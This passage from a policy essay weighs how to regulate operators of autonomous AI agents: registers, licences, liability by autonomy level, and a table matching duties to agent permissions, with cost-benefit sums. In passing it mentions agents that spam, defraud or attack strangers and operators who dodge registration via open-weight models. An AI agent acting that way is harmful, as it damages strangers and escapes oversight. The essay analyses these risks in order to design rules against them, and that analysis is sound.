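A register doesn't have to be public. As with drones, strangers could see a code while a court or public authority controlled access to the name. This would reduce the danger of public exposure, but the register could still leak, and South Korea's experience suggests that the benefits may be small. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services. The Constitutional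 Court struck the rule down the next year, after finding no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign websites.

#### Evasion

An operator could avoid registering by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, or by renting a machine in a country with no register. Shambaugh points out that the large AI companies' safeguards don't apply to open models on people's own computers. Anyone planning to have an agent attack people would have a strong reason not to register.

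The best reply is that the rule is meant for careless people, most of whom would register if it were easy. Websites could also refuse unregistered agents, much as mail networks refused open relays. But some agents would still pass as people, and MJ Rathbun's operator took care to stay anonymous, so a register might mostly contain people victims could already have found.

#### Advantages for large companies

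Registration and approval are much less of a burden for a company with lawyers than for a hobbyist. Warner's plan would register providers. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* says the plan's list would cover software providers that people can use to establish human ownership of an agent. People who now build their own agents might have to switch to a company's product to keep using large platforms.

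Warner's supporters could reply that the bill helps small companies, because a platform with its own agent would have to give competitors equivalent access. That protects start-ups but not hobbyists. A fairer version would let individuals register their own agents for a few dollars, as drone owners do, without taking on the duties of companies that sell agents to the public.

### Matching the rules to the agent's permissions

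Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, propose sorting agents into five levels by how independently they act. Liability would stay largely with the user at the lowest two levels and move towards developers at the higher ones. They base this on British law for self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

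That approach is useful for dividing liability between operators and companies, but it is a poor basis for operators' duties. In Britain, a self-driving car needs official authorisation and a company takes responsibility for how it drives, but nobody does the same for an agent assembled at home. Sorting agents only by autonomy could also reward an operator for telling an agent not to ask questions. Soder and colleagues partly address this by proposing standards of care for how users configure their agents.

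Permissions are a better basis for operators' duties because the operator grants them. The levels in the table below are illustrative, and no government has adopted them. Each level includes the rules of the levels above it.

| What the agent may do | Main risk to strangers | Rules that would be proportionate | Would a licence be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Overloading a small website | Published norms and safe defaults | No, the risk is too small |
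| Act in the operator's own accounts | Mistakes in shared systems, such as bookings | Approval by default for steps that can't be undone | No, safer defaults would do more |
| Contact or affect strangers | Spam, false statements, interference with other people's records | A label and a contact that reaches a human; approval by websites that want it | Usually not |
| Run code or spend money unattended | Fraud, attacks on other computers, large unauthorised commitments | Registration where a bank, host or platform can check it; a duty to stop after a warning | Only for unusually dangerous uses that someone can check |

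Registration shouldn't cover everyone. The read-only agent in the earlier invented example, for instance, caused an expected 50 cents of harm a year. If registering took ten minutes, valued at $30 an hour, and cost another $5, the total would be $10. Spread over three years, that is more than $3 a year, over six times the harm registration could prevent.

It isn't always clear whether an agent acting in its operator's own accounts will affect strangers, as the gym case shows. Operators can't know about every software flaw that lets this happen. Approval for irreversible steps is worth having even in one's own accounts, because it protects strangers when an action would unexpectedly affect them.

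The strongest objection to requiring a licence for agents that can affect strangers is that a lighter rule would prevent most of the harm. In the earlier example, an agent that could alter strangers' bookings caused an expected $300 of harm a year, and requiring approval reduced this to $60. Suppose a licence lasts five years, costs $35 and takes five hours of study at $30 an hour, for a total of $37 a year. If licensed operators caused 20% less harm, the licence would prevent $60 of harm a year without an approval requirement, which is more than it costs, but only $12 with one.

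The cost of a licence is less of an obstacle for agents that run code or spend money unattended. The riskiest agent in the earlier examples caused an expected $4,000 of harm a year, so a $37 licence would pay for itself if it cut that harm by 1%. The harder problem is enforcement, as it is with compulsory insurance. As with CB radio, careful people would probably get the licence and many others would ignore the requirement.

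A licence for this level would also cover far more people than its description suggests. OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default, so someone who installs it to sort email may be operating at the highest level without having chosen to. Making it ask by default would move many operators to a lower level with almost no inconvenience to them. Legislators should try this first and see how many people deliberately change the setting back before they consider testing every hobbyist.

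A bank could check that an agent is registered before giving it its own payment card, and a cloud company could do the same before hosting it. These companies often already have the customer's payment details, so the extra loss of privacy would be fairly small. The checks wouldn't cover an agent that runs on its owner's home computer and uses the owner's ordinary card.

A licence would be justified on all four questions for a narrow group of agents. Agents that control vehicles or heavy machinery could injure people, their operators' skill matters, and an inspector can find the machine. The law already requires, for example, a licensed person behind an agent that runs an amateur transmitter. A licence would not be justified for an agent that manages email, books classes or writes a blog, because lighter rules would remove much of the risk and nobody could tell who was breaking the law.

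Requiring operators to get approval before running agents makes more sense after an incident than before one. If an operator ignored an official warning and the agent then harmed someone else, a regulator or court could forbid the operator to run agents unattended until they had shown that the problem was fixed. Such an order would still be hard to enforce against anonymous operators. But it would burden only people who had already left a harmful agent running despite a warning, and anyone who broke it would do so knowingly.
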